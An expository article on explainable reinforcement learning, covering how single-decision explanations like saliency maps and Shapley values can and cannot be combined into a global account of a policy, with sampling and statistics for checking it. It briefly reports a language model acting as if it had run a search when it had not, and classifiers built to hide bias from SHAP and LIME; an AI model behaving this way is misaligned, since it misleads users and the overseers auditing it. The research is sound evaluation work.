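# Building a global account of an agent's policy from explanations of single decisions

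## What a policy is and what an explanation of one decision says

An agent is a system that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a program that plays a video game, steers a car, or books a flight by calling other software. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick each action. In most modern agents, that rule is encoded in the weights of a large neural network and nobody can read it directly, so researchers try to explain it from outside. Many of their methods explain one decision at a time, but people who have to approve, debug or work beside an agent usually need to know what it does in general. Researchers call an explanation of one decision *local* and an explanation of the whole policy *global*.

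Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step the agent receives a *state*, which is whatever information it has to go on, and takes an *action*. The environment then produces a reward (a number) and a new state. A run of successive states and actions is a *trajectory*. The *return* from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

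$$r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

A policy $\pi$ gives, for each state $s$, a probability $\pi(s,a)$ of taking each action $a$. Some policies put all the probability on one action. The *Q-value* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. When the agent sees only part of its situation, researchers speak of an observation instead of a state. In either case, explaining a decision depends on the information the policy receives.

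These terms also apply to agents built on language models. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) models such an agent as a policy that chooses each action based on the interaction so far, which consists of the user's request, tool results, and the agent's own earlier steps.

### A driving agent with three inputs

Real policies are too big to print, so we use a toy example here. A driving agent receives three yes-or-no features: whether there is a slow car ahead (S), whether the left lane is free (F), and whether there is fog (G). It changes lane if there is fog, or if S and F both hold. Otherwise it stays in its lane. S and F each hold in half of the states the agent visits, independently of each other and of fog. There is fog in 1% of the states.

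| Fog | Slow car ahead and left lane free | Share of visited states | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | both | 24.75% | change lane |
| no | one or neither | 74.25% | stay |
| yes | both | 0.25% | change lane |
| yes | one or neither | 0.75% | change lane |

In clear weather the agent drives sensibly. In fog it moves left even when a car is in the left lane, which happens in one out of 200 visited states. Since the whole policy fits in four lines, anyone can check exactly where a description of it is wrong.

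### Attribution

The most common explanation of a single decision is an *attribution*, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the choice. For agents that work from images, this is usually a saliency map, a heat map laid over the image that is brightest where the image contributed most to the choice.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps by blurring a small patch of the current video-game frame, running the network again and measuring the change in the scores for the available actions (half the squared distance between the old and new scores). They repeated this every five pixels across the frame to build each map. Their agent for the tennis-like game Pong beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. As the agent lined up that shot, the map was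 bright around its own paddle and almost nowhere else, not even at the ball. Right after the shot, only the ball was bright. Either map alone would be a badly wrong description of what the agent relies on in Pong. From the sequence of maps, Greydanus and colleagues inferred something about the policy that no single map shows, namely that the agent had learned a precise routine that exploits a fully predictable opponent.

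The other main kind of attribution uses the Shapley value, a 1953 formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, treat the features of a state as the players and the probability of the chosen action as the payoff. With $N$ the set of features, feature $i$ receives

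$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|N|-|C|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

where $v(C)$ is the probability of the action when only the features in the subset $C$ are known. In words: reveal the features one at a time in some order, note how much the probability changes when feature $i$ appears, and average that change over all possible orders.

A voting example shows why the averaging matters. In a parliament of 100 seats, parties A and B hold 49 each and party C holds 2, and a bill needs a majority. Any two parties can pass it together, but none can pass it alone. The party that joins second therefore always turns a losing group into a winning one. Each party comes second in a third of the orders, so all three have a Shapley value of 1/3, even though C has only 2 seats. Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only division that meets four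 conditions. The shares must add up to the total payoff, interchangeable players must get equal shares, a player who never changes a group's payoff must get zero, and the shares in a weighted sum of games must be the same weighted sum of the shares in each game.

The formula does not specify how to evaluate a policy when a feature is unknown, and a network needs all its inputs. Beechey and colleagues average the policy's choices over the states the agent actually visits that match the known values. In their example, a vehicle follows the arrows on road signs and ignores the distances printed on them. Its route has two junctions, the first with a sign pointing right that reads 10 miles and the second with a sign pointing left that reads 2 miles. For the right turn at the first junction, direction and distance each get 0.25, because on this route either one is enough to predict which way the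 vehicle will go. Filling in the unknown feature without regard to the known one would give the unused distance a zero, but would require querying the policy on signs that are not on the route, such as a right arrow with 2 miles. Attributions computed from visited states therefore depend partly on the route. Beechey and colleagues also warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning.

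### Right action, wrong reason

An explanation can predict what the agent does and still misstate why. *Fidelity* is the share of states, from a stated distribution, in which an account predicts the policy's action. An explanation is *faithful* if it names what the decision depends on. One can test this by changing the input and seeing whether the action changes. Many authors don't distinguish the two terms. For example, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) define fidelity in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* as how faithful an explanation is to the true prediction.

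The driving agent shows how much the two can differ. The account "it changes lane when there is a slow car ahead and the left lane is free" has a fidelity of 99.25% over visited states, because it fails only in foggy states where those two conditions do not both hold. But in 74.25% of visited states, the weather is clear and the agent stays in its lane, and adding fog would make it change lane. Its action in those states therefore depends on fog, which the account omits.

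Measurements on real systems show something similar. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how well one language model can stand in for another, using eleven models and a set of yes-or-no reading questions. They compared the models' confidence in their answers, and how much that confidence changed when they deleted a sentence from the prompt. The median agreement between models ($r^2$, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation) was 0.718 for confidence and 0.451 for the effects of deletion. The gap narrowed when they separated the questions by correct answer, and it reversed on questions that both models got right, so some of the high agreement on outputs came from both models giving the same answer.

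Faithfulness is also harder to test than its definition suggests. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure, sufficiency, checks whether the named features alone are enough to support the output, and another, comprehensiveness, checks whether the support drops when those features are removed. Suppose the driving agent is in fog, behind a slow car, with the left lane free, and someone explains its lane change by the fog. The agent still changes lane when the other two features are switched off, so the explanation passes on sufficiency. It also changes lane when only the fog is switched off, so the explanation fails on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct because the decision had two separate grounds, either of which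 was enough.

### What a global account can be about

"What the agent does in general" can refer to at least three claims. An account may describe the agent's behavior, as the table above does for the driving agent. It may identify the features the agent relies on, which here are all three, although fog rarely comes up. Or it may identify the agent's goal, which the table doesn't show. The same four lines could describe an agent whose designer rewarded it for leaving the right-hand lane in fog, or an agent that rarely encountered fog in training and learned a bad response to it.

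There is experimental evidence that moving from the second claim to the third is risky. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained agents to play Ms. Pacman with four different goals: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked them to pick the goal, which guessing would get right 25% of the time. People who saw saliency maps were right 22.5% of the time, and their most frequent answer was wrong for all four goals. Accuracy was 28.7% with a sentence describing the agent's next action and 34.9% with a summary of the rewards it expected. Only a video of the agent acting from a similar moment in its training raised accuracy clearly above chance, to 53.0%. The study covers only one game and one set of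 methods, but knowing what the network responded to evidently gave these people almost no help in identifying the agent's goal.

Few researchers try to explain an agent's goals directly. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) pooled three surveys of the field and counted 192 papers that explain policies, 105 that explain single actions, and 3 that explain what the agent is optimising.

### Why single explanations do not add up

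For several reasons, combining faithful explanations of a thousand individual decisions would not give the policy.

Each explanation applies to only one decision. A thousand clear-weather explanations of the driving agent's lane changes can all correctly cite the slow car and the free lane, but none of them shows what the agent would do in fog. Some patterns also can't be seen in any single decision. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that plays the same song in answer to a tenth of all requests. Each choice is fine on its own and leaves nothing to explain, but the song plays too often. With language-model agents, the problem can be in the sequence of steps. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found that attribution gave stable rankings of features for one-off predictions but could not reliably diagnose why a multi-step run had failed.

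Features also interact, so how much one matters can depend on the values of the others. A slow car determines the driving agent's action only when the left lane is free and the air is clear, which is 49.5% of visited states. In the foggy state with a slow car and a free lane, changing any one feature leaves the action the same, so a method that tests features one by one would report that none of them matters there. Shapley values handle this case better because they consider features in combination, but they still reduce the interaction to one number per feature, without identifying the combination that produced it.

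The last difficulty is specific to agents, because an agent's actions help determine which states it meets next, while an image classifier's outputs don't affect which pictures it receives. On the same roads, S would be true much more than half the time for a more timid driver that stayed behind slow cars. Any average over visited states therefore reflects both the policy's rule and the consequences of following it. For example, Beechey and colleagues prove that averaging a feature's signed Shapley values for an action over the agent's own visited states always gives zero, whatever the policy. The way the states are sampled is therefore part of the claim. Milani and colleagues make the same point about simplified copies of a policy, which are based only on the states and actions in the example runs and may fail in new situations.

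### How the field divides its methods

Some explanations fall between local and global. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) explains what a policy will do within a fixed number of moves from the current state, which is more than one decision and less than the whole policy. In a small enough environment, every state is within that number of moves, so the explanation covers the whole policy. *A Survey of Global Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Amitai and Amir, 2024) divides global explanations into readable representations of the policy or its environment, demonstrations of the agent at work, and sets of logical rules.

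*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers published up to 2024. The largest group, 88 papers, makes the policy itself readable. In 54 of these, the agent learns a readable policy from the start. The other 34 build a *surrogate*, a simpler model trained to imitate an existing policy, and 17 of these surrogates are decision trees. Another 29 papers summarise a policy, mostly by showing selected sequences or critical states. Classification is partly a matter of taste. For example, Milani and colleagues classify trees as explanations of single actions, since a tree also gives a reason for each action.

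Many works explain single actions, including 32 on saliency maps and 13 that use SHAP, the standard tool for approximating Shapley values. Very little of this research is used to explain whole policies. Only 6 of the 29 summaries that Saulières counts are built on SHAP. Most researchers who want a global account train a surrogate or pick out scenes, and both methods have drawbacks. *STACHE* (2025) says that surrogates "suffer from fidelity gaps" while saliency maps can be unreliable.

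## Fixing the claim and sampling the states

The question "What does the agent do?" has no single checkable answer, so a global account needs specific claims, each with a quantity, the states it covers and how far off the number may be. For example, instead of claiming that a driving agent "drives sensibly", a report could claim that it moves into an occupied lane less than 1% of the time in the states it visits on these roads.

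### From a question to a number

Rachum and colleagues propose a general form for such quantities. A *behavior measure* is any function

$$m : \Pi \to \mathbb{R}$$

that takes a policy from the set $\Pi$ of possible policies and returns a number. The larger the number, the more strongly the policy shows the behavior. They give behaviors four properties, based on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's view of habits as tendencies to act in certain ways in certain situations. A behavior consists of actions, so speeding up towards another car is a behavior but the resulting crash isn't. It recurs across episodes, where an *episode* is one complete run of the agent. It comes in degrees. Finally, it has a scope, and what the agent does outside that scope is irrelevant to it.

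For the music recommender that plays one song too often, $m$ could be the probability of playing that song, averaged over a fixed list of requests. A value of 0.1 would be very odd in a catalogue of millions of songs, and "why is $m$ so high?" is a question about the pattern.

The examples that Rachum and colleagues give are mostly averages of this kind:

$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D}\bigl[f(\pi(\cdot \mid o))\bigr]$$

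Here $D$ is a fixed set of observations and $f$ is a function of the policy's action probabilities. To measure tailgating, for example, we can restrict $D$ to observations in which the car is close to the one ahead and set $f$ to one minus the probability of slowing down. We can calculate the measure without driving the car, and because $D$ doesn't depend on the policy, we can test two agents on exactly the same situations. If an account predicts action $h(s)$ in state $s$, its fidelity is the average probability that the policy takes $h(s)$. Fidelity therefore has the same form as the tailgating measure, and the sampling problems below apply to both.

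The scope of a claim can greatly change the measured rate. The driving agent moves left into an occupied lane in 0.5% of all visited states, 1% of visited states where the left lane is occupied, and 100% of those where it is also foggy. Someone estimating how often the agent will cause trouble needs the first figure, and someone looking for the bug needs the last.

Choosing $D$ by hand is difficult. Rachum and colleagues describe two agents that both overtake, one pulling out 20 meters behind the slower car and the other 10 meters behind it. A measure built from observations at 20 meters could wrongly suggest that the second agent hardly overtakes. Their collision measure for a simulated highway uses six hand-picked observations, each from two steps before a crash. A policy could score well on those six and still crash in other situations.

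### Which states to sample

The earlier account, "the driving agent changes lane when there is a slow car ahead and the left lane is free", is always right in clear weather and wrong in three quarters of foggy states. If a share $g$ of the states are foggy, and the other two features are as common as before, the account's fidelity is $1 - 0.75g$.

| States | Share with fog | Fidelity of the account |
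|---|---|---|
| The agent's own visits | 1% | 99.25% |
| Expected use on a foggier route | 20% | 85% |
| All eight combinations of the features, equally weighted | 50% | 62.5% |
| Episodes deliberately started in fog | 100% | 25% |

The same account can score anywhere from 25% to 99.25% depending on the states it is tested on, so a fidelity score means little without a description of those states.

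**States the agent visits** are the easiest to collect, and common situations automatically count for more. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the policy's long-run distribution of visited states because it is the distribution of the policy being explained. Recorded states often follow a slightly different distribution. Many agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and earlier versions of the policy produced much of what is in it. Weighting the records can correct for this, but it works poorly if the buffer contains few of the states that the final policy visits often.

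Even an accurate sample cannot show what the agent does in places it never goes. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins et al., 2022) gives the example of an agent that always starts in the top-left room of a small grid world and takes nearly the same path to its goal each time. No recording, however long, would show how it behaves in the top-right room.

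**The expected conditions of use** are closer to what most people want to know. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions for these conditions at OpenAI. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted several kinds of misbehavior. Across 60 pairings of a misbehavior with a model release, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

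Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. Most of the large errors apparently came from differences between the test setup and the real product rather than changes in what users wrote. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Sampling realistic states for an agent with tools therefore means reproducing how the tools respond as well as what the user says.

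Forecasts of this kind also go out of date. When Williams and colleagues used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent private ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. A new feature or group of users could produce states that no past conversation contains.

An evaluator can reach some of those states by **deliberately varying the starting points**. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide states into those the agent reaches by following its own policy, those that only another policy would reach from the same start, and those that no policy could reach from there. To get states of the second kind, they let the agent take some random actions, or gave it control midway through a game played by a human or another agent. To get states of the third kind, they edited the game.

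They used Amidar, a game like Pac-Man that gives points for traversing line segments. In one example, they filled in one segment before the game began. This left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell by a factor of ten. The agent had always started from the same position in training, so the problem would never have appeared in its ordinary games.

Many random starting states could never occur in practice, so Frost and colleagues used a second, exploring policy to steer the agent somewhere new, then handed control back to the agent's own policy. They showed people the resulting videos and asked them to pick out the agent's behavior in an unfamiliar room. These people were right 36% of the time, barely better than the 33% expected from guessing. People who saw randomly chosen ordinary runs were right only 4% of the time, so the ordinary runs had misled them.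 Each group had only ten people, and on a second task, predicting success or failure, the type of video made no significant difference.

A computer can also search for revealing starting states. Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, use an evolutionary algorithm that mutates and recombines starting states. It scores each one by how much the resulting run differs from those already collected, including in how confidently the agent acts. This is a good way to find exceptions, but not to estimate how common they are, because how often each kind of state comes up depends on the search.

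Checking **the whole state space** leaves no state out, so it needs no statistics. This is easy for the driving agent, which has only eight possible states. But each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of states, and thirty features give more than a billion. Engineers call this state explosion, and *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) presents sampling from simulated runs as a way to ease it.

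Aiming for completeness can also be misleading. For an agent that sees images, almost every possible input is meaningless noise, and Witty and colleagues see no reason to expect good behavior on such inputs. Rachum and colleagues add that a policy may learn arbitrary actions for observations it never encounters. An account could get all of those actions wrong and still give users what they need.

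### How many states

Suppose we draw states independently from those the driving agent visits. The chance that none of 100 states contains fog is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. With 300 states it falls to about 5%. Even a sample that contains fog may not expose the account's mistake, since the account is right in a quarter of foggy states. Its overall error rate is 0.75%, so the chance of finding no errors is 47% with 100 states and falls to 5% only with about 400.

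When a sample contains no exceptions, we can still put an upper limit on how common they are. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent states is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so with 95% confidence the rate is below about $3/n$. Drug companies use the same rule to limit the possible risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. A hundred states without an exception are compatible with exceptions in 3% of states, three times the share of fog.

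Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to safety tests of language models. If a model produces harmful output on one prompt in a thousand, a test will find nothing 59% of the time with 520 prompts and 12% of the time with 2,100. If the rate is one in ten thousand, a test with 10,000 prompts will find nothing 37% of the time. Kaur also points out that finding no failures in a sample from one distribution sets no limit on the failure rate under another, unless we assume something about how the two are related. Without such an assumption, 300 clear-weather states can't limit our estimate of how often the driving agent misbehaves in fog.

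Estimating a fidelity, rather than ruling out common exceptions, takes more states. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. To be within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

independent states. For 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.05$, which gives about 4,600.

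Fewer states are enough with the Clopper-Pearson interval, which Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) recommend in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*. It uses the exact probabilities of each possible count and needs about 2,450 states in the worst case, when the true fidelity is 50%, and fewer when fidelity is close to 100%. They warn against the usual textbook interval, which misses the true fidelity more often than its stated error rate. For example, if a sample contains no exceptions, that interval has zero width, as if the fidelity were certainly 100%. They also warn against sampling until the interval looks narrow enough, which breaks the guarantee even for Clopper-Pearson.

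A margin of error of 2 percentage points is too wide for the driving agent. The account is wrong in only 0.75% of visited states, so an estimate with that margin can't distinguish it from a perfect one.

### States from the same episode

All of these numbers assume independent states, but states usually come in episodes, and neighboring ones are often nearly identical. Let $n$ be the total number of states, $m$ the number in each episode, and $r$ the correlation between the account's success in two states of the same episode. Then the sample is worth about

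$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

independent states. For 50 episodes of 100 states with $r = 0.2$, the denominator is 20.8, so the 5,000 states are worth about 240.

Longer episodes barely help. With 1,000 states per episode, the 50 episodes contain 50,000 states but are equivalent to only 249 independent ones. However long the episodes are, that figure cannot exceed 250, the number of episodes divided by $r$. Doubling the number of episodes instead of lengthening them would raise it to about 480. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) describes the same limit for human ratings. If the ratings are correlated, some levels of precision are impossible to reach by adding more ratings to a single group.

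The correlation also depends on what we are measuring. Suppose fog always lasts for a whole episode and affects 1% of episodes. Then $r$ is 1 for the presence of fog, and each episode counts as a single observation. The probability that none of 50 episodes has fog is $0.99^{50}$, or 61%. Reusing the figure of 240 from above would wrongly give 9%. Reducing the probability to 5% requires about 300 episodes, which is 30,000 states at 100 per episode.

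*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a way to calculate the uncertainty without first estimating $r$. For each episode $c$, take the difference between each state's score and the overall average, and add these differences up to get $D_c$. The standard error of the average is then about

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

If scores within an episode tend to be high or low together, the differences add up instead of cancelling out, and the standard error grows. But this calculation can't correct for fog missing from the sample. If all 50 episodes are clear, the account scores 1 in every state, so every $D_c$ and the standard error are zero.

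When a sample contains no exceptions, it is safer to apply the $3/n$ rule to whole episodes. After fifty episodes without an exception, the policy could still have exceptions in up to about 6% of episodes. Kaur warns against putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into an exact interval such as Clopper-Pearson, which needs a count of independent trials, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) avoids the problem by counting each independently simulated run as one sample when it uses Hoeffding's inequality to estimate a neural policy's reward.

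Published results don't always make the unit clear. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 test prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. The card therefore gives the share of prompts that led to at least one harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which matters more to users.

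### Sampling rare and costly states more often

Plain sampling usually misses very rare events. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million (the chance is about 10%). They suggest sampling risky cases more often and then correcting for the oversampling.

The correction is called importance sampling. Let $p(s)$ be how often a state occurs in the conditions we care about, $q(s)$ how often we sample it, and $f(s)$ the quantity to average, such as 1 if the account is wrong and 0 if it is right. The estimate is

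$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\, f(s_i)$$

so a state that we sample ten times too often counts for a tenth as much. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) uses this method to test automated cars on rare dangerous events. On average the estimate equals the true value, as long as every state that contributes to that value has some chance of appearing in the sample.

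For the driving agent, suppose we sample 200 foggy states and 200 clear ones. Fog makes up 1% of visits but half of the sample, so each foggy state gets a weight of 0.02. The account will be wrong in about 150 of them. The estimated error rate is then $150 \times 0.02 / 400$, or 0.75%, which is correct. The standard error is about 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.43 for 400 states sampled the ordinary way. But we now have only 200 clear states, so even if the account has no exceptions in them, the $3/n$ rule still allows exceptions in up to 1.5% of clear weather.

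Some states deserve extra attention because mistakes there do more harm. If $f(s)$ is the harm done by the account's error in state $s$, the most efficient sample draws each state in proportion to its frequency times $f(s)$. Nobody knows $f(s)$ in advance, but one rough guide is the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions. The sampler can also learn which states to draw. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, train one to produce whole trajectories that are likely to end in failure, since a failure may take a long chain of unlucky events.

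Reweighting goes badly wrong if the sampler draws some kinds of state far too rarely. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. Suppose half of all fog comes at night, so that foggy nights make up 0.5% of visits, but the sampler draws one only once in 10,000 times. A sample of 400 will usually contain none, and the estimate will silently omit every error made on foggy nights. About 4% of samples will contain one, with a weight of 50. If the account is wrong there, that single state adds 12.5 percentage points to the estimated error rate.

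Choosing the weights also requires knowing how common fog is where the agent will be used, so reporting the results for each kind of state separately is more useful. The account of the driving agent has a fidelity of 25% in fog and 100% in clear weather, and anyone who knows how often their own roads are foggy can calculate the overall fidelity on those roads.

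## Checking the explanations of single decisions

A good sample of states does not help if the explanations collected in them are wrong. Averaging a thousand attributions cancels out random errors, but not an error that all of them share. Anyone combining explanations should therefore test some of them first.

### From a heat map to a testable claim

Researchers long skipped checking explanations of single decisions. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about game-playing agents in 90 papers that rested on saliency maps. In all 46, researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain the agent's behavior. They gave further experimental evidence for only 3. Some claims could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

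Atrey and colleagues proposed a fixed form for such claims: certain objects are bright on the map, so the agent has learned to recognize something specific, which leads it to behave in a specific way. They tested three claims by changing the state of the game itself and redrawing the maps.

The first claim came from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The map was bright at a tunnel through the wall of bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel should be bright wherever it is. But the tunnel became dimmer when the experimenters shifted the bricks to the left and brighter when they shifted them to the right. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, didn't restore the original pattern.

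The second claim was that an agent playing Amidar used the displayed score to navigate the board. It was based on maps in which the score was often as bright as the player's figure. The experimenters reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, usually because it died early, while the brightness of the score hardly changed. The agent evidently responded to the score, but nobody could have predicted from the maps which changes would lower its reward.

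The third claim was that enemies in Amidar grow brighter on the maps as they approach the player, a pattern Atrey and colleagues had noticed themselves. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no substantial correlation between the enemies' distance from the player and their brightness, and moving the enemies closer or further away barely changed their brightness.

The Breakout and enemy tests measured the saliency maps, not the agents' actions. They show only that the maps were poor evidence that the agents aimed at tunnels or avoided nearby enemies, and the agents may still have done so. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't confirm them.

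### The Pong agents and the opponent's paddle

One of the untested claims in the survey came from Greydanus and colleagues, who concluded from their maps that their Pong agent had overfitted to a particular opponent. Later experiments with other Pong agents support this conclusion and suggest a reason for the overfitting that the maps didn't reveal.

In the standard game, the opponent's paddle always follows the ball. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes agents that learned to beat this opponent, often scoring the full 21 points. The agents did no better than random play against a human or against an opponent that followed the ball only as it approached. Apparently they had been using the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to where the ball was.

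*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports the same shortcut in a more readable kind of agent, which chooses actions with a decision tree over named objects. In Pong, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 0.996.

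The experimenters then examined ordinary agents that play from images. Saliency maps for these agents marked the ball and both paddles, as expected for a sensible player. The agents scored 16.4 on average, compared with 14.6 for a human and −20.7 for random play. When the experimenters made the opponent invisible but left its play unchanged, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play.

The opponent's paddle was bright on all of the maps, so they had not marked the wrong objects. But a map doesn't show how an agent uses the marked objects, and people assumed the most sensible explanation.

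The 2021 result, in which the opponent stayed visible and only its movements changed, counts against the objection that the agents may have failed because they never saw a picture without an opponent in training. Delfosse and colleagues also used a variant from *HackAtari* (2024), a collection of modified Atari games, in which the visible opponent stands still after returning the ball until the player hits it. They regard the results on both variants as evidence against the maps. When they retrained the readable agent without the opponent in its inputs, it could play both the normal game and the one with the invisible opponent, so the shortcut was unnecessary.

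The problem extends beyond Pong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of agent on simplified versions of the games they had trained on. Unlike people, the agents did far worse on the easier versions. A drop in score shows that an agent relies on some shortcut, but identifying the shortcut requires a more specific change, such as hiding one paddle.

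### Action, performance and value estimate

An attribution can also be correct but answer a different question from the one its reader has in mind. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) distinguished three questions about a decision in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, and their 2025 paper developed them into a single framework. The same Shapley formula answers all three, but each uses a different $v(C)$, the payoff when only the features in $C$ are known.

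To explain the **action** $a$ in state $s$, the payoff is the probability of that action, averaged over the visited states that match the known features:

$$v(C) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a)$$

To explain **performance**, it is the return the agent would actually get if it had to act on the known features alone whenever it was in $s$, and acted normally everywhere else:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_C}\bigl[\text{return from } s\bigr]$$

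Here $\mu_C$ is the policy with that one handicap. To explain a **value estimate** $\hat V$, meaning someone's prediction of the return, the payoff is the average prediction over the matching states:

$$v(C) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s_C)\,\hat V(s')$$

The vehicle that follows road signs shows the difference. It loses 1 point per move and gains 10 for reaching the destination. At the first junction, both turns lead there by equally long routes. At the second, a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map. The direction and the distance on a sign get equal values here, so each number in the table applies to both.

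| What the attribution explains | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Performance | 0 | 2.5 |
| Value estimate | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The first sign determines which way the vehicle turns but has no effect on its return. It lowers the value estimate because it shows that the vehicle is still far from its destination, so the −0.25 does not mean that the sign is harming the vehicle.

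The same confusion appears in several earlier studies that applied SHAP to an agent's value estimates. Beechey and colleagues point out that the results explain neither what the agent does nor how well it performs. For example, when perfect players play noughts and crosses, every game is a draw, so the value estimate is always zero and every square gets an attribution of zero. Even the two squares whose marks force the agent to block its opponent get zero, although they get the highest attributions in an explanation of the agent's performance.

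### What to put in place of an unknown feature

All of these calculations need values for the features treated as unknown. Researchers call these values the *baseline*, and a different baseline can change the result completely.

Suppose the driving agent is in clear weather with no slow car ahead and the left lane occupied. It stays in its lane. The table gives the Shapley values for staying under three baselines.

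| Source of the unknown values | No slow car | Left lane occupied | No fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the agent visits (1% fog) | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.009 |
| All eight combinations, equally weighted (50% fog) | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.458 |
| One clear state with a slow car and a free lane | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The policy, state and action are the same in every row, yet the importance of the absence of fog ranges from by far the highest of any feature to zero. Adding fog is the only single change that would make the agent change lane here. In the first row, its absence still gets a very small attribution, because fog is so rare that learning the air is clear barely raises the probability of staying. None of the rows is wrong, but an attribution is incomplete without its baseline, just as a fidelity score is incomplete without the states it was measured on.

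Some baselines also produce inputs that could never occur. SHAP fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones, which makes sense only if the features are independent. Atrey and colleagues note that when a saliency method blurs part of a screen or paints over an object, it produces a picture that the game would never draw, and the network's response to it may be meaningless.

A dishonest developer can exploit this. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) attacked SHAP and another common tool, LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of an input. They built classifiers that were biased on real inputs but appeared unbiased on artificial ones. Since both tools rely heavily on artificial inputs, the bias doesn't appear in the explanation. *SHLIME* (2025) looks for a defence against this attack.

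In the road-sign example, the only real signs are a right arrow with 10 miles and a left arrow with 2 miles. Suppose a manipulated vehicle goes by the distance on these two signs but follows the arrow on any other sign. At the first junction, a tool that fills in features independently will also test a right arrow with 2 miles and a left arrow with 10 miles. The vehicle follows the arrow on both, so the tool assigns the full 0.5 to direction and zero to distance, even though the vehicle uses only distance on its real route.

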